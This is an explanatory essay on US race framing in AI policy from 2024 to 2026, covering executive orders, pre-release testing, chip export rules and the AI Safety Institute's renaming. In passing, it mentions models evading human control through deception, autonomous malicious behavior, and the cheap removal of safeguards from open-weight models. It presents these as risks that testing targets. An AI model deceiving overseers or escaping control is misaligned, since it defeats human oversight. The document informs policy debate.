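# How US administrations framed AI as a race, and what it meant for safety policy

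## The argument that the United States must win an AI race

Race framing presents artificial intelligence (AI) policy as a contest between countries, usually the United States and China, that one side will win. The Biden and Trump administrations both adopted it but drew different conclusions about safety. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argued that safety helps the country move faster, while Vice President JD Vance treated worry about safety as an obstacle. Around the November 2024 election, the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, wrote that both parties agreed the country had to keep its lead over China. It asked whether Washington could promote safe use of AI if speed was the main goal.

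### The starting point in 2024

The main federal rules on advanced AI at that time came from Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October. It covered large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception.

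Companies developing such models had to tell the government about their training plans and how they protected the training process from intruders. They also had to report who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who has them can use to run it) and how the weights were guarded. They had to share the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers look for dangerous abilities and flaws. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were.

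Until the Commerce Department wrote its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. When Biden signed the order, no company was known to have trained a general-purpose model above the 10^26 threshold. Companies did not need a license to release a model, even if its test results were worrying.

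Biden directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to write guidelines for these tests. In November 2023 the department announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) at NIST, to test models and develop ways of testing them. The department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. CAISI describes itself as industry's main contact in the government for testing, and it now also compares Chinese models with American ones.

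Much of the outside pressure for such testing came from the AI safety community, which consists of researchers, non-profits, funders and some company staff who work to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Its members disagree about the race. Some want American companies to slow down together even if China refuses a deal, as tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) do in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Others want careful American companies to stay in front because they think only a leader has time to spare for safety.

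### National power, and how close China is

Spelled out, the race argument runs as follows:

1. Leadership in AI will decide national power.
2. China is close behind.
3. Speed wins the contest.
4. Safety measures cost speed.

So safety measures should be few.

Presidents of both parties have endorsed something close to the claim about power. President Biden's January 2025 order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), called AI "a defining technology of our era" and pointed to its uses in logistics, intelligence and cybersecurity. Eleven months later, President Trump's order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that American leadership would promote "dominance across many domains".

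The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) argues more concretely, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, that whoever controls AI models that can do long programming projects has an enormous strategic advantage. One common measure of progress is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Scaling01 says this length doubles about every four months. At that rate, the tasks would be 64 to 512 times as long in two or three years, and models would be doing work that takes people months or years.

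The main objection is that rivals catch up quickly, so a lead decides national power only if the leader can do something lasting with it before they do. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party described one such case. An American developer had found in September that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Zhipu's model is open-weight, so anyone can download it, and the committees put the cost of removing its safeguards at a few thousand dollars.

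The same case is strong evidence that China is close. The committees concluded that officials could no longer assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. But in January 2026, President Trump said the United States led "by a lot". *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) reported his claim and cited experts who put the lead at a few months.

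The estimated gap in months between American and Chinese models depends a good deal on the method. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into one score and compares when each country reached a given score. CAISI (2026) borrows a technique from school testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between the model's ability and the question's difficulty. It estimates each model's ability from thousands of answers, then finds which earlier American model had the same ability. CAISI used the same approach in its 2026 *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (Z.ai is Zhipu's newer name). The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and counts the days since a public American model first matched them.

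| Estimate by | Chinese model | Date | Lag behind US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models since 2023 | To early 2026 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cybersecurity |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 93 days |

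Much of the difference between the estimates comes from the choice of benchmarks. V4 Pro appeared about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected. CAISI, which had committed to its tests in advance and kept some of them private, estimated a gap of eight months.

Raschka's estimate of a three-month gap is the most recent, but Qi Ruifeng, a Chinese AI entrepreneur, argues in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026) ("Why are American models ahead again?") that the gap has started to widen. Qi notes that no Chinese model is now in the top ten on Artificial Analysis's main index, where Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47. That is partly because the test changed. Kimi ranked fourth before the firm made the index harder in October. The 2026 measurements suggest a public US lead of three to eight months, probably less in everyday coding and more in research-level mathematics.

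All these figures are backward-looking, measuring how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. scaling01 also estimated how long followers would need to reach the leader's present position. For Mythos Preview, the central estimates were 8.6 months for Moonshot, Kimi's developer, and 8.8 months for Z.ai, well above the backward-looking gap in the same analysis.

Another objection to the claim that China is close is that some of its progress may come from distillation, or training its models on the outputs of US ones. According to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), Anthropic has attributed to four Chinese firms at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through some 49,000 fraudulent accounts. These are a company's allegations about its competitors, and SCSP, a US technology-policy group, cautions that benchmark scores cannot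 separate copying from real Chinese engineering. But if China's progress depends heavily on copying, it could be close behind the United States without being able to overtake it.

### What would count as winning

The claim that the fastest developer will win is most persuasive if AI models come to do much of the work of building better models, a process known as recursive self-improvement. A lead of a few months might then grow instead of shrinking. Qi suspects that this process is one reason American companies are widening their lead again.

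RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) describes the AI race as a "diffusion marathon", in which the advantage goes to the country that spreads AI through its economy and institutions. It rejects the view, which it attributes to national security circles, that the race is a sprint won by the first country to introduce artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The China researcher Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI. Their "AI Plus" initiative is meant to put AI into manufacturing, healthcare, education and government services.

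If they are right, a month's delay at the frontier (the best performance of the day) matters much less than years of good or bad adoption. But it is hard to tell in advance which view is correct. Tilmanr and Schaeffer think recent evidence suggests that very advanced AI may arrive sooner than expected, which would strengthen the case for a sprint.

"Winning" can mean at least three things: having the most capable models, putting AI to military and economic use fastest, or holding the largest share of the world market. A country can be ahead on one and behind on another. The United States has the best models, but Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, outranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a public comparison of text answers and cost 40 percent less (Axios, *China just erased America's AI lead*, 2026). For many customers, that makes it the better product. Williams (2026) warns in *China's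 Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. The House committees found Chinese open-weight models already in wide use across the American economy.

Selling advanced AI chips to China shows why the distinction matters. These sales help US market share, at least in chips, because American firms earn the revenue and Chinese developers keep building on American hardware instead of switching to domestic suppliers. But they hurt the US lead in models. TIME reported in 2026 that China had plenty of energy to run AI chips, but that a shortage of chips was the bottleneck for Chinese AI, and that looser export controls could relieve it.

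The sales also weaken the US position in how quickly each country puts AI to use, because chips are needed to run models as well as to train them. A country with more chips can run more copies of a model and put them to work faster. The gain in market share is also partly offset, since a Chinese company with more chips can serve more foreign customers with its own models. Two officials who both want the United States to win can therefore take opposite positions on chip sales, as many did when the Trump administration allowed some.

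### What safety measures cost

The last premise is that tougher safety rules could slow American companies just as China accelerates, as Axios put it in July 2026. Tests take up staff and computing time, and customers wait while they run. Uncertainty about future rules can also cause delays. Scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models that summer partly because their legal position was unclear. Another worry is that small burdens grow. When Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the computer scientist Andrew Ng objected that computing power keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold would eventually catch small companies, and that reporting duties tend to become heavier over time.

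The premise is flawed because safety measures differ widely in cost. Filing a report costs little compared with a training run that crosses the 10^26 threshold, but halting training for a month is expensive. Testing before release falls in between, and its cost depends on what the developer does in the meantime.

Take a hypothetical case. A rival is six months, or 180 days, behind, and every new American model must go through a 30-day test before release. (The test length has a real counterpart: Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, in the Federal Register, provides for voluntary government access of up to 30 days before a model goes to other trusted partners.)

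Suppose first that the developer stops all work during the test, which is the case that should worry a supporter of testing. The rival gains 30 days, which cuts the lead by a sixth, from 180 days to 150. With three new models a year, the developer loses 90 days a year, and its lead is gone in two years if the rival keeps its pace.

Now suppose the developer keeps training the next model while testers examine the finished one. The test does not delay the next model's completion, so the developer's lead in what it can build is still 180 days. Customers get each model 30 days later, which reduces the lead in release dates to 150 days. It stays at 150 because the delay is the same for every release.

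The delay between internal access and public release already affects estimates of the American lead. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April. Scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing by American companies could mean the true lead is about a month longer than the public one, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached their scores earlier with private models.

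The test still delays sales by 30 days, which matters if winning means market share, and keeps everyone outside the company from using the model during that time. It can also slow development itself if the testers find a fault that takes retraining to fix, or if they need computing power that the next model would have used. A rule that kept the developer from using the new model in its own research during the test would set it back further, and the setback would grow as AI did more of that research.

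However, a rival that relies on distillation, or learning from American models, has to wait for those models to be released. SCSP cites a report that the Chinese firm MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. To the extent that Chinese progress depends on distillation, delaying a release slows both sides. For this reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer think the usual question about the lead is the wrong one, and ask instead how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down, which nobody has estimated well.

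Even a measure that clearly delays development may be worth having. Axios warned about tougher rules, but it also warned that looser oversight raises the risk of releasing dangerous capabilities. The four premises lead to "few safety measures" only if the days lost to testing would do more harm than whatever the tests would have caught, and none of the premises is about that.

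## Safety as a means to lead: the Biden memorandum and chip export rule

The Biden administration agreed that the United States had to lead in AI, but it rejected the premise that safety measures slow development. Its main statement of this position was the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024; "the Memorandum"), signed on 24 October. The Memorandum told agencies to adopt AI more quickly and to test American models for dangerous abilities. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added the diffusion rule, a worldwide export rule for advanced AI chips and some model weights. The Trump administration withdrew the diffusion rule in May 2025 and replaced the Memorandum in June 2026.

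### Testing under the Memorandum

Biden presented American leadership as good for safety. He wrote that losing the country's technological edge would "erode safety, human rights, and democratic norms worldwide", and that a leading United States could work with like-minded countries to reduce misuse and accidents. In his view, success included leading in setting international norms as well as having the best technology.

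Section 3.3 made AISI the government's main contact for AI developers. It gave the institute 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their public release. AISI was to check whether a model could:

- help with offensive cyber operations;
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons;
- carry out malicious behavior autonomously;
- automate the development and deployment of other models with these abilities.

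Cyberattacks and weapons are mostly dangers from people misusing a model. The other two items are closer to what many in the safety community fear most, which is a model that does harm without anyone telling it to, or that helps produce more such models.

AISI was supposed to share its findings and suggested fixes with the developer and the president's national security adviser before a model's release. But companies could decline the tests, and AISI had no power to delay a model that did badly on them. The institute had already started testing. It and its British counterpart published the results of pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December.

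Some dangers are hard to test without secret information. To judge a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon, for example, the tester has to know the correct answer. So the Memorandum gave the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to develop fast classified tests of models' cyberattack abilities, and the Energy Department the same time to work on nuclear and radiological tests. The department then had to show that it could finish a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. Where appropriate, its testers would also train the model further to see whether that brought out abilities the original had not shown. For chemical and biological threats, agencies only had to draw up a roadmap for classified testing and start a pilot project.

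All of these deadlines fell after Biden left office on 20 January 2025.

### Does safety speed things up?

Sullivan introduced the Memorandum the same day in a speech at the National Defense University. Much of it was about speed. He said the United States had to deploy AI in its national security agencies faster than its rivals did in theirs, because a country with the best models could still lose if others put AI to use first. This is closer to the race for adoption described earlier than to the race to build the most capable model.

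He then argued that safety would speed the adoption of AI, because people are slower to experiment with and adopt a technology they don't trust. His example was the early railways, where safety standards allowed trains to run faster.

Safety testing could plausibly speed up adoption. An intelligence agency that cannot tell when a model is likely to fail will either use it sparingly or have people check everything it produces. If a 30-day test before release saves the agency 60 days of its own checks, the agency can start using the model a month earlier.

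Sullivan's argument is weaker when applied to AI development. A company that stops work for a 30-day test loses 30 days, however much its customers trust the result. Even the gain in adoption depends on agencies relying on the test instead of repeating it, and the Memorandum left each agency, not AISI, to judge whether a model was fit for national security use. Sullivan tied his argument mainly to a separate set of rules for how agencies use AI, and it supports those rules better than it supports testing frontier models before release.

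The railway comparison has another problem. In 1893 Congress required American railroads to fit air brakes and automatic couplers, so competing lines all had to bear the cost. An American testing program puts no such burden on Chinese developers, and the worry in the race argument is about the competitor who does not have to comply. (The tests were voluntary for American companies too.)

In its *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, praised the larger role for AISI but urged the government to move from voluntary commitments to compulsory requirements. It also cautioned against "a purely competitive approach to AI development", arguing that the United States had to work with strategic competitors as well as allies. Sullivan mentioned talks with Chinese officials in Geneva that May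 and said Washington should always be willing to discuss AI risks with Beijing. But a deal with China was not among his three lines of effort, which were American leadership, national security uses and partnerships abroad.

### What replaced the Memorandum

After the 2024 election, the Institute for Law & AI noted that President Trump could rescind the Memorandum on his first day, but that national security policy often carries over from one administration to the next. Trump left the Memorandum in place for more than 16 months, then rescinded it and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

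The new directive blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption". Sullivan claimed the opposite, and neither side gave figures on how quickly agencies adopted AI with or without the rules. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) added that the old Memorandum imposed "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single suppliers.

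NSPM-11 keeps AI testing but gives it a different purpose. The NSA and the director of national intelligence must write standard methods for testing AI used in national security, and agencies must make sure the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Nguyen and Horowitz disagree about how much this differs from Biden's approach. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change, since both presidents wanted human commanders to remain accountable. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, points out that Biden sent frontier-model testing through a civilian standards body, while Trump moved it inside the national security agencies and made assurance a term of their contracts.

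Nguyen's point matters more for catastrophic risk, because an agency that tests what it buys may never examine a dangerous model it doesn't plan to use. A separate voluntary review, also created in June 2026, covers some of that gap. Civil-liberties groups had a different complaint. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

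### How the chip rule worked

The diffusion rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), came from the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It controlled both advanced chips and model weights, because training an advanced model takes thousands of these chips running for months, but anyone who steals the finished weights can copy them anywhere almost instantly. One of the rule's stated aims was to gain time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights and the largest chip clusters spread around the world.

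The rule began with a license requirement for advanced chips sold to any country, then treated countries differently:

- Buyers based in 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally buy without a license or a cap if they certified that they would follow certain conditions.
- China, Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran, stayed under the existing strict controls.
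- Everyone else, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, could buy up to a national cap.

BIS set the caps in "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training AI at the time, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its score is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The cap for one country through 2027 was 790 million, or about 49,900 H100s, which matches the 50,000 in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

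| Allowance | Processing performance | In H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, per year, with no license | 26.9 million | About 1,700 |
| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | About 49,900 |
| The same country after a security agreement with Washington | Up to 1.58 billion | About 99,800 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | About 40,000 |
| The same company in 2027 | 5.06 billion | About 320,000 |

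The small orders in the first row and sales to approved companies, which had to meet security standards, did not count toward the national cap. The White House said most orders were small enough to fall in the first row. BIS set the company allowances to lag about a year behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. Approved companies from the partner countries could build more freely, but could place no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one country outside the partner group. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

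The cap of 50,000 H100s would not have kept a determined country from training a model with 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110. In 16-bit arithmetic, which developers commonly used for training, an H100 is rated at about 989 trillion operations per second, half its 8-bit speed. If a country put its whole cap into one cluster and ran it at 40 percent of that 16-bit speed, the cluster would perform about 2 × 10^19 operations per second and reach the threshold in about two months. BIS was relying on frontier models to grow well beyond that size.

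The rule used the same threshold for model weights. It required a license to export the weights of a closed model (one whose developer does not publish them) trained with more than 10^26 operations, and BIS would normally refuse licenses for countries outside the partner group. Companies based in partner countries could still store such weights in most of the world if their data centers were secure enough. Foreign customers could also keep using the models over the internet, because the rule controlled only where the weights were stored.

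BIS exempted open-weight models because it knew of none above the threshold and judged that, for now, the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, since no one would have reason to steal a model when a better one was free to download. The rule would therefore exempt more closed models as open ones improved. With Chinese open-weight models now only months behind, it would cover little more than the newest American models.

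Approved data center operators needed a yearly outside audit against the government's standards for highly sensitive cloud systems, vetting of staff with unescorted access, and either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. They had to keep controlled model weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave through any connection to those machines. If a connection was fast enough to leak a model's weights within six months, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow, reviewed interface. For a one-terabyte model, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes per second, slower than most home internet connections. Operators had until January 2026 to meet the strictest of these conditions.

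### Withdrawal and sales to China

Nvidia opposed the rule from the start. Ned Finkle, its vice president for government affairs, argued in January 2025 that the restrictions would weaken American competitiveness and do little for security. Anthropic supported the rule but proposed changes in comments to the government in April. To make smuggling harder, it proposed lowering the number of chips that buyers could get without a license. It also suggested spending more on enforcement and letting some capped countries buy more chips if they had strong security.

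On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's compliance deadlines, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and hurt relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. The complaint about burdens is debatable, since the rule exempted small orders. The diplomatic complaint is stronger, because only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the partner group.

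The diffusion rule had left the controls on China itself unchanged, and the Trump administration changed those separately. In April 2025 it halted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit within US export limits for China, and three months later it allowed the sales again (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December Trump also approved sales of the H200, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. By the measure BIS used for its caps, an H200 counts as one H100, or nearly seven H20s.

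BIS then approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records released by a House committee in November and reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). That is almost 18 times the cap the diffusion rule would have set for Poland or India, ignoring differences in the chips' power. Three people told The Information that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

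Far fewer chips seem to have arrived. The committee's records mark the chips as "Approved, not shipped", and Kessler told Congress in July that only a very small quantity of H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China's own import restrictions are part of the reason. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing had admitted the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. Most of each company's US-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, still had to stay outside the mainland.

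American policy now permits many more chip sales than it did in 2024, while China limits chip imports and builds up its own chip industry. China's actions weaken the argument that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. Chips outside the mainland are still useful to Chinese companies, because a model trained in another country can serve customers anywhere.

### The safety community's dispute over export controls

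Members of the safety community disagreed about whether to support chip controls. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies build a clear lead in AI, partly by limiting rivals' access to chips, and then offer to share the benefits with countries that joined it. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, replied on LessWrong that month in *The Hopium Wars*. He argued that nobody knows how to control AI that is smarter than people, so a coalition racing to build it first would lose control of it just as its rivals would.

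The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its annual report on 19 November 2024. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely responded in *China Hawks Are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, posted on the EA Forum and LessWrong, that the commission had offered little evidence that China was running such a race. If he was right, the American program could itself start one. Kyle Chan's 2026 testimony that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI fits Lovely's view, but it doesn't show how they would have reacted to an American crash program.

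Supporters of the controls replied that a lead allows time for caution. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei wrote that democracies with a clear lead could use part of it to learn how their models work before building much stronger ones. A three-month pause gives up first place if a rival is two months behind, but uses only an eighth of a two-year lead.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang supported chip controls but opposed the crash program. They warned that rivals might sabotage an American Manhattan Project, but they still wanted governments to track advanced chips and keep them from dangerous users. Chip controls slow a rival without requiring the United States to speed up, so they need not feed a race in the same way.

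It can still do so indirectly, if the rival takes it as a hostile act and puts more money into its own chips. China's import limits in 2026 show how much it wants to stop relying on foreign chips, but they came while Washington was loosening its controls, so they are poor evidence that the controls caused this. Amodei's argument also depends on the leader slowing down when its lead allows, which neither the Memorandum nor the diffusion rule required any company to do.

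## Safety as an obstacle: the revoked order and the Paris speech

The Trump administration accepted the premise, which Sullivan had rejected, that safety measures slow AI development. Within a month of taking office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 and ordered a search for other Biden policies that might hold AI back, and Vance argued at a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the future. The government kept its testing institute but changed its name and tasks. People working on AI safety had to decide how to deal with an administration that distrusted the word "safety".

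### What ended and what stayed

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, hours after his inauguration. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) listed it 59th among the 78 Biden actions it revoked. The reasons Trump gave for revoking them concerned diversity programs, immigration and climate policy, not AI.

Trump gave his reasons on AI three days later in *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". China does not appear in the text, and the word "safe" appears only in the title of the order he had revoked. The administration said separately that Biden's order had placed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies.

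According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*, revoking Biden's order had little substantive impact because agencies had essentially finished the tasks he gave them. That is fair for one-off work such as studies and guidelines. But *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025) pointed to a major exception, the duty of companies building the most powerful models to share details with the government before release. That duty would have applied to each new model above the threshold, but the revocation ended it immediately.

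The Commerce Department had been trying to make the reporting duty routine. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) described a draft rule under which companies would report every quarter on their plans for the next six months. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reported that the department's regulatory agenda still listed the draft at the final-rule stage in September 2025, after the order behind it had been revoked. However, an agenda entry creates no duty and can remain long after officials have lost interest in the rule.

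Trump ordered three White House officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that conflicted with his policy of AI dominance. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions. The same officials had 180 days to write an action plan, and the White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memos on how agencies buy and use AI.

The revised memos, issued in April, were milder than the rhetoric. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) found more continuity than change. Agencies still had to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and allow for human intervention. A new requirement made them disclose any waivers publicly, but their compliance deadline moved from December 2024 to April 2026. So the government kept most of the safeguards on its own use of AI but stopped requiring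 developers to tell it about their most powerful models.

Trump also kept Biden's January 2025 order on building AI data centers. *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (Frazier, 2025) attributed this to Trump's wish to see the industry grow. Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that favors AI safeguards, called the 23 January order "a placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy.

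### Vance's argument in Paris

Vance explained more of the reasoning on 11 February at the AI Action Summit, the third in a series that Britain had started in 2023 to discuss AI safety. He began by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He compared AI to the steam engine and warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". On this view, the main danger is losing AI's benefits. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a rejection of the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should restrict a technology until its makers have shown it to be safe.

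His examples of harmful regulation were European. He said the cost of complying with the EU's privacy law had led some small firms to block European users, and that the EU's Digital Services Act forced American companies to police "so-called misinformation". Neither law was written to test whether a model can help someone build a weapon, so the examples are weak evidence that such testing is harmful.

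He also credited America's "open regulatory environment" with attracting investment. But private American investment in AI grew while Biden's order was in force, from $67 billion in 2023 to $109 billion in 2024, according to Stanford's AI Index. The order may have slowed that growth, but it was not killing the industry.

In the best-known line of the speech, Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building, from power plants to chip factories. If power and chips are what limit American AI, then testing a finished model for a few weeks is not the main thing slowing it down. This part of the speech is therefore a much better argument for faster construction than for less testing.

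Vance did warn about authoritarian states, without naming China. He said some had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and he promised to protect American AI and chips "from theft and misuse". He told other governments that buying cheap technology from such regimes would chain them to "an authoritarian master".

Near the end of the Paris speech, Vance described holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, and compared AI to weapons that are dangerous in the wrong hands but tools of liberty in the right ones. Many people in the safety community disagree with this comparison. They too worry about theft and misuse, but they most fear a model that its own developers cannot control, which would be dangerous whoever owned it.

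Vance made his only concession to safety in one sentence, saying that his argument did not mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters". He did not specify which safety concerns still deserved attention.

### Do safety rules protect large companies?

Vance argued that the people demanding the most aggressive regulation very often already had an advantage in the market, and that when a "massive incumbent" calls for safety rules, governments should ask who benefits.

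The economics behind this are sound, since a $2 million legal bill hardly matters to a company with $10 billion in revenue but could put a startup with $3 million out of business. There were also grounds for suspicion. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate to create an agency to license the most powerful models, which would have made it harder for new competitors to catch up.

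The argument is weak when applied to the reporting duty that Trump had just ended. At the H100 speed used earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours, or about $140 million at $2 an hour. The startups and graduate students Vance promised to protect do not spend that much on a model. Andrew Ng objected that a fixed threshold would eventually cover small firms as prices fell. His objection has some merit, but if the price halved every two years, the same run would still cost $35 million after four years, and a regulator could also raise the threshold.

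Large companies don't reliably want safety rules either. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. Richards, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, praised Vance's speech and said it echoed the Chamber's own concerns. Incumbents can gain from having no rules as well as from having the wrong ones. The possibility that a proposed rule might benefit them is a good reason to check whom it covers, but it doesn't settle whether the danger is real.

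### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

The United States and Britain both refused to sign the summit's declaration. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists 58 countries, including China, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. The signatories wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", but most of their priorities concerned access, jobs, energy and development. They noted the safety commitments companies had made at earlier summits but added no new tests or limits.

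The Law Gazette noted that Washington declined to give its reasons for not signing. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* relayed reports that American officials objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. By contrast, a British government spokesperson said that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street denied that it was following the Trump administration.

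The Future of Life Institute, a safety advocacy group, urged countries not to sign the declaration because it found the text vague and unambitious. A government's refusal to sign is therefore poor evidence that it had given up on safety, and the US refusal mattered less than the Paris speech.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement that day. He expected AI to be like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. He wanted governments to make companies' safety plans transparent and enforceable, but the first item on his list was that democracies should lead in AI and keep authoritarian states from using it for military dominance. Vance could have taken the same position, so it gave Amodei common ground with the administration. But it also meant endorsing the race, which Max Tegmark criticized him for in *The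 Hopium Wars*.

### From AISI to CAISI

AISI's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February, and the American delegation went to Paris without the institute's staff. Later that month, Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported on planned job cuts at NIST, AISI's parent agency. A former Commerce official told Axios that being "allergic" to the word "safety" might not matter in the short term, but warned about losing visibility into the world's most powerful models. Fortune (2025) noted that deep cuts would seem inconsistent with the views of the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing.

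In March, Will Knight reported in *WIRED* that NIST had rewritten the agreement for AISI's outside research partners. The new version removed references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" and asked partners to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". By April the directive had also begun to reach government scientists, according to *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025).

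Lutnick announced AISI's new name on 3 June in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He complained that officials had long used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations", as CIO Dive reported, and said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The complaint doesn't fit AISI well, because its tests and guidelines had always been voluntary. Lutnick also justified much of the new center's work on national security grounds.

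| | AISI under the October 2024 Memorandum | CAISI in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
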